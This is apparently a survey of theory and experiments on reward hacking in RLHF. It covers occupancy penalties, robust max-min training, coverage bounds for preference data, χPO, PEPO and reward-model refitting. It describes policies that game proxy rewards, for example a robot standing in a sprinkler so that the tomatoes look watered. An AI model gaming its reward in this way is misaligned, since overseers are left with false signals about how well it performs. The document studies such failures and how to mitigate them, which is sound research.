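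### Small changes in actions can lead to very different states

The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities, whereas this one compares their occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities can't replace one on occupancy measures. For any such action-probability penalty from a broad family that includes KL and χ², and any scaling fixed in advance, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true return.

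In their construction, a good state leads to a bad one with a higher surrogate reward. The reference policy leaves the good state with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and the new policy leaves with probability $2(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the probability of leaving rises from 1% to 2%, and the time spent in the good state falls by a third. At a correlation of 0.8, the average true reward falls by 0.033 standard deviations. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the probability rises by 0.1 percentage points, but the loss is the same. The average action divergence can therefore be as small as we like while the loss stays constant.

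The occupancy penalty reflects the change. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ between the two policies' state distributions is 0.105. Multiplying this by 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.063, almost twice the surrogate gain of 0.033.

The failure comes from averaging the divergence over steps. The discounted sum of the per-step KL divergences is about 0.013 at both values of $\gamma$ and is always at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. For a language model that writes one answer, the two are equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to differ once language models hold long conversations or use tools.

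### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the surrogate leaves out the political damage from lockdowns. In the glucose simulator, it gives the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In the gridworld, a robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The RLHF test used a 70-million-parameter reward model as the surrogate and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward.

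To penalise the occupancy measure, they trained a discriminator like AIRL's to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the ratio from the reward. They call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

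| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Surrogate, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
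| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The difference is clearest for glucose, where the action penalties didn't improve performance and the occupancy penalties closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

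The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. In RLHF, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. In traffic, the χ² penalty on states alone did worse than either action penalty. Each entry also uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer couldn't identify without observing the true reward.

### The worst reward that fits the correlation

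Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the surrogate and train the policy against the worst one. This worst case has an exact formula, which gives a second lower bound:

$$\Delta_r \ge \rho\,\Delta_{r̂} - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{r̂}^2}.$$

To see why, split the true reward as $z = \rho\hat{z} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,u$, where $u$ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the surrogate under the reference policy. The new policy gains $\rho\Delta_{r̂}$ from the first term. The effect of the second term depends on the weight $w - 1$, whose mean square is $\chi^2$. The component of this weight proportional to $\hat{z}$ has mean square $\Delta_{r̂}^2$ and cannot change the mean of $u$, so only the remainder, with mean square $\chi^2 - \Delta_{r̂}^2$, can. Applying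 Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder gives the bound, and the worst $u$ is a negative multiple of the remainder.

Laidlaw and colleagues' proof uses the whole χ² divergence, including the part that raised the surrogate reward. With a correlation of 0.8 and a surrogate gain of 0.5 standard deviations, the two bounds on the true gain are:

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
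| 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.125 | −0.12 |
| 4 | −0.875 | −0.76 |

The second bound is never lower, but both become positive at exactly the same point, when

$$\Delta_{r̂} > \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The newer bound therefore guarantees larger gains, but only in cases where the older bound already guaranteed a gain. If scores on a single prompt are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.8, the condition holds for best-of-N sampling up to $N = 21$. If the true reward is also normally distributed, its average keeps rising at every $N$, so the condition can be much stricter than necessary.

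Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, and also with a version of ORPO whose discriminator had more training. The worst-case rows are in standard deviations of the true reward, and glucose true rewards are in thousands:

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| True reward, ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
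| True reward, ORPO with more discriminator training | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | – |
| True reward, max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Worst case, ORPO | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.51 | −1.84 |
| Worst case, max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −1.37 | −0.10 |

The max-min method had a better worst case in every environment, but ORPO had a higher true reward in traffic, the gridworld and RLHF. Tuning may explain part of ORPO's lead, since Liu and colleagues chose their own method's settings by the worst case and note that ORPO's were chosen using the true reward.

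The worst-case figures leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. In the traffic environment, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time in this unvisited region and the max-min policy spent none. Liu and colleagues attribute ORPO's visits to an undertrained discriminator, which underestimates how unusual such behaviour is. More training roughly halved the time spent there, but the true reward also fell.

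### Checking the bounds in practice

Both guarantees depend on $\rho$ and $\chi^2$, which nobody knows. Laidlaw and colleagues concede that no general condition ensures a positive bound. For every correlation, they construct environments in which a policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. They argue, however, that a developer can estimate the bound for a particular policy, and that if the bound is positive, the true return must have improved.

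Estimating the correlation requires measurements of the true reward. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and using the lower end of a confidence interval for the correlation. With 100 independent labels and a sample correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, which is narrow enough to be useful.

The divergence is harder to handle. For a language model, the weight of each sampled answer is simple to calculate, but a few very rare answers can dominate the average. Even a perfect estimate would be large when the KL divergence is large, because $1+\chi^2$ is always at least $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is at least 148, so with a correlation of 0.8 the surrogate reward would have to rise by at least 89 standard deviations before either bound became positive. A correlation of 0.99 would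 still require a rise of about 21 standard deviations.

So far, the published measurements don't support the reply. Every worst-case value in the table above is negative, even though most of the policies improved the true reward. In traffic, the max-min policy's true reward rose by 12.7 standard deviations while the bound allowed for a fall of 268. Since both bounds are positive in the same cases, Laidlaw and colleagues' version wouldn't have confirmed these gains either.

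Assuming more about the true reward helps. Liu and colleagues also tested a version in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. Its worst case was +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic simulator with only the surrogate reward's features, but fell to −0.12 and −0.17 with the true reward's features.

The negative values also show that training didn't maximise the max-min objective. The reference policy has a surrogate gain of 0 and a χ² of 0, so its worst case is 0, which is better than that of any trained policy in the table. Either the estimated divergences were too high or the optimiser failed to return to the reference policy.

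The results depended heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine values of this correlation, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four of the environments. Only 13 of the 36 settings gave a higher true reward than the reference policy. In traffic, values of 0.3 and 0.4 worked well, but the other seven made the policy worse than no training. In the gridworld, the max-min policy's true reward was 8.24 at 0.4 but 0.16 at 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy.

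## What preference data can guarantee

Coverage bounds start from the reward error on the data, which developers can reduce by collecting more comparisons. Since comparisons reveal only differences between scores, the natural measure is the root-mean-square error in those differences,

$$\varepsilon_n = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x;\; y, y' \sim \nu}\left[ \left( e(x,y) - e(x,y') \right)^2 \right]},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and both answers come from the data distribution $\nu$.

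### How fast the error falls

Suppose people compare the same two answers $n$ times, and one is truly $z$ points better. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $z$ is the log-odds of the observed win rate. Its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n\,\sigma'(z)}$, where $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ is the slope of the logistic curve. A standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons if the answers are equally good, 15,000 if they are 5 points apart, and 2.2 million if they are 10 points apart. People choose the worse answer 0.7% of the time when it trails by 5 points and 0.2% when it trails by 6, so only these rare choices distinguish the two cases. The slope shrinks like $e^{-z}$, which is why the constants in these guarantees grow exponentially with the range of the reward.

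Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the rate for a linear reward $\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features, such as the last hidden layer of a language model. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y'))(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y'))^\top$ over the compared pairs. If the comparisons determine $\theta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

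$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta-\theta)} \;\le\; \frac{c}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}}.$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the score differences over the compared pairs, $c$ is a universal constant, and $R$ is the largest difference in reward that the model allows. (The published lemma has $R/2$ in the exponents, but its proof gives $R$.) Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

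Even without the exponential factor, large-sample theory gives a mean squared error of at least about $4d/n$. With 4,096 features, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 would take about 1.6 million comparisons, over five times as many as the largest set in the gold-model experiments. The effective number of features may be much smaller, since Zhu and colleagues expect meaningful answers to occupy a low-dimensional part of the feature space.

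### Differences the data leave open

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains only the directions in which compared answers differ. Suppose people compare answers A with B and C with D, a thousand times each, but never compare across the two pairs. If the reward model has a separate score for each answer, adding 5 points to both C and D fits the data equally well. If the policy gives all four answers equally often, this raises the advantages of C and D by 2.5 and lowers those of A and B by 2.5. Adding the same constant to all the prompt's answers would leave the advantages unchanged.

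A reward model with shared features fills such gaps by extrapolation. The theorems make this safe by assuming realisability, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. They also assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which can fail when annotators differ. Suppose half of the annotators follow Bradley–Terry with rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for three answers, and the other half choose at random. Overall, the first answer beats the second 69% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. Bradley–Terry then implies that the first beats the third 83% of the time, but the actual figure is 74%.

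Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, such as neural networks, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of comparisons grows. They leave proving a bound that does shrink to zero as an open problem.

### Covering every policy or one good policy

To turn $\varepsilon_n$ into a statement about the trained policy $\hat\pi$, compare it with some good policy $\pi_c$. Treat the whole answer as one action, let the data come from the reference policy, and write $C^\pi$ for the coverage coefficient $1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, averaged over prompts. By the change of measure from the last section, the fitted reward misjudges a policy's improvement over the reference by at most $\varepsilon_n\sqrt{C^\pi}$. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the fitted reward, it scores at least as well as $\pi_c$ under $r̂$, so

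$$J_r(\pi_c) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon_n\left( \sqrt{C^{\pi_c}} + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}} \right).$$

The first term depends on a comparison policy, which we can choose to be well covered. The second depends on the policy that training produces, and training favours answers that the reward model overrates. A guarantee made before training must therefore assume a bound on $C^\pi$ for every policy that training could produce, an assumption called all-policy coverage. Single-policy coverage bounds $C^\pi$ only for the comparison policy $\pi_c$.

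Language models can't satisfy the stronger condition. A policy that always gives one answer has a coefficient equal to one over that answer's reference probability. For a 500-token answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 60%, that is about $10^{111}$. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that high-dimensional problems rarely meet the coverage assumptions behind reward-estimation guarantees.

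The weaker condition is realistic if the comparison policy spreads its probability over many answers. For example, a policy that draws $N$ answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest true reward has a coefficient of $N^2/(2N-1)$ if there are no ties. This is 8.3 for $N = 16$, regardless of answer length. Nobody can run this policy without the true reward, but it can still serve as the standard for judging a trained policy.

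### When maximising the fitted reward fails

A few lucky results can mislead an algorithm that ignores uncertainty. Suppose people compare each answer with the same standard answer. Answer A is 0.5 points better than the standard, and 400 comparisons estimate its lead accurately. Another 50 answers are each 1 point worse than the standard, with only four comparisons each. Any one of these has a 6% chance of winning at least three of its four comparisons, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 96%. An answer with three wins gets a fitted score of $\log 3 = 1.10$, so an algorithm that maximises the fitted reward picks it over A, which is truly 1.5 points better.

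A pessimistic method chooses the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, not the highest estimated score. If the bound is two standard errors below the estimate, it is 0.29 for A and −1.21 for the answer that won three of its four comparisons, so the method chooses A. An answer that won all four would have no finite maximum-likelihood score, which is one reason the theorems assume bounded rewards. But its true win rate could plausibly be as low as 40%, which corresponds to a score of −0.42, so the method would still choose A.

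Zhu and colleagues prove that the failure can persist however many comparisons there are. In their counterexample, answers have two relevant features with true weights −1 and 0.1. People compare answers 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature, $n-1$ times. They compare answers 2 and 3, which differ only in the first, once. Answer 2 is a point worse than answer 3 but still wins that comparison 27% of the time, with these results when $n$ is large:

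| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after the upset | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | about −1.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | about −1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | just below 0.10 |

A single win pushes the first weight as high as the model's size limit allows, so the policy that maximises the fitted reward picks answer 1 and loses a full point. The expected loss is therefore about 0.27. The theorem states a loss of at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$, but the proof covers only $n$ above 500. The lower bounds in the table assume that one comparison rules out almost no value of the first weight.

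Pessimism selects answer 4, even though it appears in no comparisons, because its reward depends only on the well-measured second feature. With fewer than about 1,600 comparisons, two standard errors exceed answer 4's lead of 0.1, and pessimism typically selects answer 3 instead, which lowers the reward by only 0.1.

The counterexample changes with $n$ so that the rare pair always gets exactly one comparison. If the pair got a fixed 1% of the comparisons, maximising the fitted reward would eventually succeed as $n$ grew. The case with a single comparison is more relevant to language models, because any dataset leaves very many possible answers with at most one comparison.

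### Why pessimism needs only one covered policy

Let $J_{\text{low}}(\pi)$ be a lower confidence bound on a policy's true return, and let $\hat\pi$ maximise it. Then

$$J_r(\pi_c) - J_r(\hat\pi) = \left[ J_r(\pi_c) - J_{\text{low}}(\pi_c) \right] + \left[ J_{\text{low}}(\pi_c) - J_{\text{low}}(\hat\pi) \right] + \left[ J_{\text{low}}(\hat\pi) - J_r(\hat\pi) \right].$$

The second bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises the lower bound. The third can't be positive as long as the bound is valid. The sum is therefore at most the first bracket, which depends only on the uncertainty about $\pi_c$.

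For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most a constant times the product of the estimation error above and a coefficient that measures how well the compared feature differences cover $\pi_c$. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a given value of this coefficient. The method needs known features and an explicit confidence region, which a fully trained neural network doesn't provide. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty serves a similar purpose.

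### The χ² penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose. The natural penalty is the coverage coefficient itself. If $\hat\pi$ maximises $J_{r̂}(\pi) - \beta C^\pi$, then moving from $\hat\pi$ to $\pi_c$ raises the fitted return by at most $\beta C^{\pi_c} - \beta C^{\hat\pi}$, so

$$J_r(\pi_c) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon_n\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}} + \beta C^{\pi_c} + \left( \varepsilon_n\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}} - \beta C^{\hat\pi} \right).$$

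The bracket is at most $\varepsilon_n^2/(4\beta)$ however far the trained policy has moved, because the penalty grows faster than the possible error. Choosing $\beta = \varepsilon_n/(2\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}})$ gives a total of $2\varepsilon_n\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}$.

Suppose true rewards on a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and $\varepsilon_n = 0.1$. The best of 16 answers by true reward gains 1.77 on average, and the trained policy falls short of that by at most 0.57, so it gains at least 1.19. Compared with the best of 1,000 answers, the policy could fall short by as much as 4.5, which is more than the average gain of 3.24 for that best answer.

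Huang and colleagues turn this into a small change to DPO, called χPO. DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the reference. χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips the reward differences. This corresponds to penalising the χ² and KL divergences together. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.005$, an answer can become at most around 200 times likelier than under the reference, compared with $e^{200}$ times without the χ² term.

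An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. The reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time and a worthless one 49.9% of the time. Two other answers have a probability of 0.05% each. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the reward model has to learn which is which. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The fitted reward may then favour the wrong one, with these effects:

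| β | KL: P(bad rare answer) | KL: true return | χ² and KL: P(bad rare answer) | χ² and KL: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.457 | 0.002 | 0.395 |
| 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.433 | 0.003 | 0.479 |
| 0.05 | 0.957 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.488 |

Always giving the safe answer would earn 0.5. A well-chosen KL penalty of about 0.145 still earns 0.470 here, but a slightly smaller one earns much less. Huang and colleagues describe a more elaborate case in which no KL penalty works well.

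Their theorem bounds the shortfall by a constant times

$$V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_c}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, $V_{\max}$ bounds the differences in implicit reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. Clipping can control $V_{\max}$. Realisability requires one of those policies to be the exact optimum of the penalised true objective, which nobody can check for a language model.

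For a billion 16-bit parameters and a reward range of 5, the expression falls below 5 only at around $10^{19}$ comparisons, even with perfect coverage, which is far more than anyone could feasibly collect. The best β also depends on $C^{\pi_c}$, which is unknown. If β is chosen without knowing it, the bound grows linearly with $C^{\pi_c}$ instead of with its square root.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline:

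| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, χPO does not outperform DPO by more than the noise across three seeds. Its performance drops less than DPO's at bad settings, partly because the same β gives a stronger total penalty in χPO.

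The guarantee also requires that the preferences come from a single reward. If preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a good policy is one that no other policy beats. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering one such policy is then not enough for any algorithm to find a good policy, because the data may contain no information about the answers that could beat it.

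### When the data distribution is unknown

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the compared answers. Many public datasets break this assumption. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) replaces the explicit penalty with disagreement between models. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. The final probability of an answer is proportional to the lowest probability any policy gives it, after a correction for each prompt. An answer that benefited from a lucky comparison in one part gets little support from the policies trained on the other parts.

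With bounded rewards, the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_c}\, e^{R_{\max}}\, |\mathcal{X}|\, |\mathcal{A}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and answers, and $C^{\pi_c}$ now measures coverage by the unknown data distribution. The proof covers only the tabular case, in which every answer has its own parameter. Language models are far from this case. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers of 500 tokens, the theorem would call for more than 36,000 policies in the ensemble.

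The experiments used far smaller ensembles, typically two or three policies, and combined the policies token by token. After training on UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its starting version 76.1% of the time with PEPO and 70.7% with χPO, each at its best epoch. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. Larger ensembles did worse on two of the models, as the theory predicts, because each policy is trained on less data. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have such a guarantee for general policies when the data distribution is unknown.

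### Collecting comparisons during training

Online methods collect comparisons of the current policy's answers instead of relying on one fixed dataset. Theorists measure their performance by regret, the sum of the policy's shortfalls over $T$ rounds.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a large family of penalties that includes KL and the mixture of χ² and KL. After each round, its first algorithm refits the reward and adds a bonus to answers whose scores are still uncertain. The bonus is optimistic rather than pessimistic, which makes sense because the next comparisons will test those answers. Regret in the penalised objective grows only like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. A second algorithm avoids the bonus, which takes a lot of computation, and has a shortfall of order $1/T$.

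These rates are faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ because the penalised objective is flat near its optimum. With a KL penalty, a small reward error $e$ lowers the objective by about $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$. The variance falls roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, so the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $\log T$. The shortfall also grows as the penalty weakens. At $\beta = 0.05$, an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.1.

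The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite set of candidate rewards that includes the true one. The bound also contains the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that fits all its past data can still mispredict new answers. This dimension is manageable for linear rewards but can be very large for general neural networks.

Many online methods use no exploration bonus and train on the latest fitted reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this also gives $\log T$ regret with a KL penalty. The penalised policy gives nonzero probability to every answer the reference policy could produce, so it keeps collecting some evidence on all of them. But if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, an answer's probability can fall by a factor of up to $e^{40}$, so collecting useful evidence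 on it may take impractically long.

Kang measures an easier quantity, the reward lost by picking the answer that the fitted reward ranks first. Total regret then stays bounded forever, and with a fixed dataset from the reference policy the expected loss falls exponentially with $n$. The key assumption is that the best answer to every prompt leads all others by some minimum margin. If an answer leads its only rival by 0.5 points, about 100 comparisons are enough to keep the chance of picking the wrong one below 5%. For a lead of 0.01, the same calculation gives 240,000 comparisons. Language models can usually rephrase a good answer with almost no change in quality, so a useful margin is unlikely to exist.

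### One label for a whole trajectory

For agents that take many steps, people often judge only the final result. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out the cost when the true return is a sum of $H$ step rewards, each between 0 and 1. With one noisy score per trajectory, their pessimistic algorithm has a shortfall of order

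$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio, at any step, between the comparison policy's and the data's probability of a state and action. They prove that the dependence on $H$ and $n$ can't be improved. It amounts to one more factor of $H$ in the number of trajectories than the known lower bound when every step has its own reward. With 100 steps and $C = 2$, getting within 10 points of the best return would take about 2 million trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms.

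For preferences between whole trajectories, the bound depends on $H$, $C$ and $n$ in the same way, but is multiplied by a constant for the comparison model. That constant probably includes the exponential factor again, because returns can differ by up to $H$ and the logistic curve is nearly flat at such differences. The theorem also assumes that the model classes contain the true reward and can closely represent the value functions the algorithm computes, which nobody has verified for a language model.

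This guarantee depends on the reward being a sum over steps. Ren and Xie prove that when a trajectory succeeds only if every step is right, some problems require on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with $C \le 2$. For example, an agent might have to enter a secret code of $H$ binary digits. Random data contain the correct digit half the time at each step, but almost never the whole code. With 30 digits, getting the expected shortfall below 1/8 takes at least 268 million trajectories.

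The coverage coefficient in that problem would be much larger if the states recorded the agent's earlier choices. A language model's state includes all the text so far, so under random data the correct 30-digit code would have a coverage coefficient of $2^{30}$, about a billion, and the same difficulty would appear as poor coverage.

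## Correcting the reward signal as the policy moves

The guarantees from preference data weaken as the policy moves away from the compared answers. Developers can respond during training by refitting the reward model for the policy's current answers or by giving less weight to scores that look unreliable. Only new comparisons add information about the true reward, while the other methods rely on information the developer already has.

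### Reweighting old comparisons

A reward model is usually fitted to answers from the reference policy, but the policy being trained changes from the first update. Suppose an answer's true reward rises by 1 point per 100 tokens up to 300 tokens and then falls at the same rate, while the reward model is linear in length. If nearly all the compared answers have 100 to 300 tokens, the best fit is close to +1 point per 100 tokens, however many comparisons there are. Once the policy writes answers of 300 to 500 tokens, the best fit to those answers is −1 point per 100 tokens, so the old reward model gives their advantages the wrong sign.

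Ackermann and colleagues call the usual fit inconsistent because more data don't bring it closer to the best reward model for the current policy. The argument holds only if the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly. If it could, the true reward would minimise the expected loss on any policy's answers, and the fit would reach it with unlimited data.

Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), refits the reward model on the old comparisons. It weights each one by how much likelier the pair of answers is under the current policy:

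$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The probabilities of the prompt and of the annotator's choice are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the importance weight. If the current policy gives each of two answers 50 times as often as the reference policy does, a comparison between them has a weight of 50 × 50, or 2,500.

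Let $W$ be the largest weight, $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison and $n$ the number of comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the refitted model's expected loss on the current policy's answers exceeds the best achievable by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + WC\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward models could fit random labels. Both terms shrink to zero as $n$ grows, but $W$ can be very large. If every token of a 50-token summary is 10% more likely under the current policy, a pair of such summaries has a weight of about 13,800. With the 278,496 comparisons in the experiments and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is about 71 times $C$, even though the excess loss can't exceed $C$.

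Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights in their language-model experiments, replacing $w$ with

$$\left( \frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w} \right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction never exceeds 10, so no weight exceeds 1.0023. A pair that is a million times rarer under the current policy still has a weight of 0.986. The new loss is therefore almost the same as the old one.

Each round trains the policy on 100,000 sampled answers and then refits the reward model. It also makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and restarts the critic. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference answers, judged by a gold model with 8 billion parameters:

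| Task | Policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate for Pythia 1B still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO alone.

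### Where the gain comes from

An ablation on Pythia 1B, with one seed, suggests that most of the gain doesn't come from the reward model:

| Change to PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 59.6% |
| Restart the critic and optimiser | 60.0% |
| Move the KL reference, keep the first reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The other 4.2 could come from the weights or from fitting the reward model again, since a second fit may not have the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. A refit with equal weights would distinguish these explanations, but the ablation doesn't include one. Stronger weighting had no clear effect. Without the cap, two rounds with exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

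Moving the reference weakens the KL penalty. If each round reached its exact optimum with the same reward model, it would multiply the policy by a factor of $e^{r̂/\beta}$, so three rounds would produce the same policy as a single run with a penalty of $\beta/3$. Ackermann and colleagues tested weaker penalties in ordinary PPO and found that they helped, but not as much as the full method. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so the result may also depend on the path training takes.

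The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, a very small reward model and no flattening. PPO's true reward rose and then fell, while three rounds of refitting came close to the best possible reward.

### New comparisons from the current policy

Sampling new answers from the current policy is of limited use without new judgements of those answers. One earlier method samples ten answers per prompt from the current policy, groups those with the same meaning, and labels an answer from the largest group as preferred. When Ackermann and colleagues tried this method on the summaries, its win rate was 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, and varied widely between seeds.

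In iterated RLHF, people compare the current policy's answers before each new round of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model compared answers to 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model.

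Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, but a reward model trained on only the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse. It had no more data than the first reward model, so the improvement came from which answers the comparisons covered rather than how many there were.

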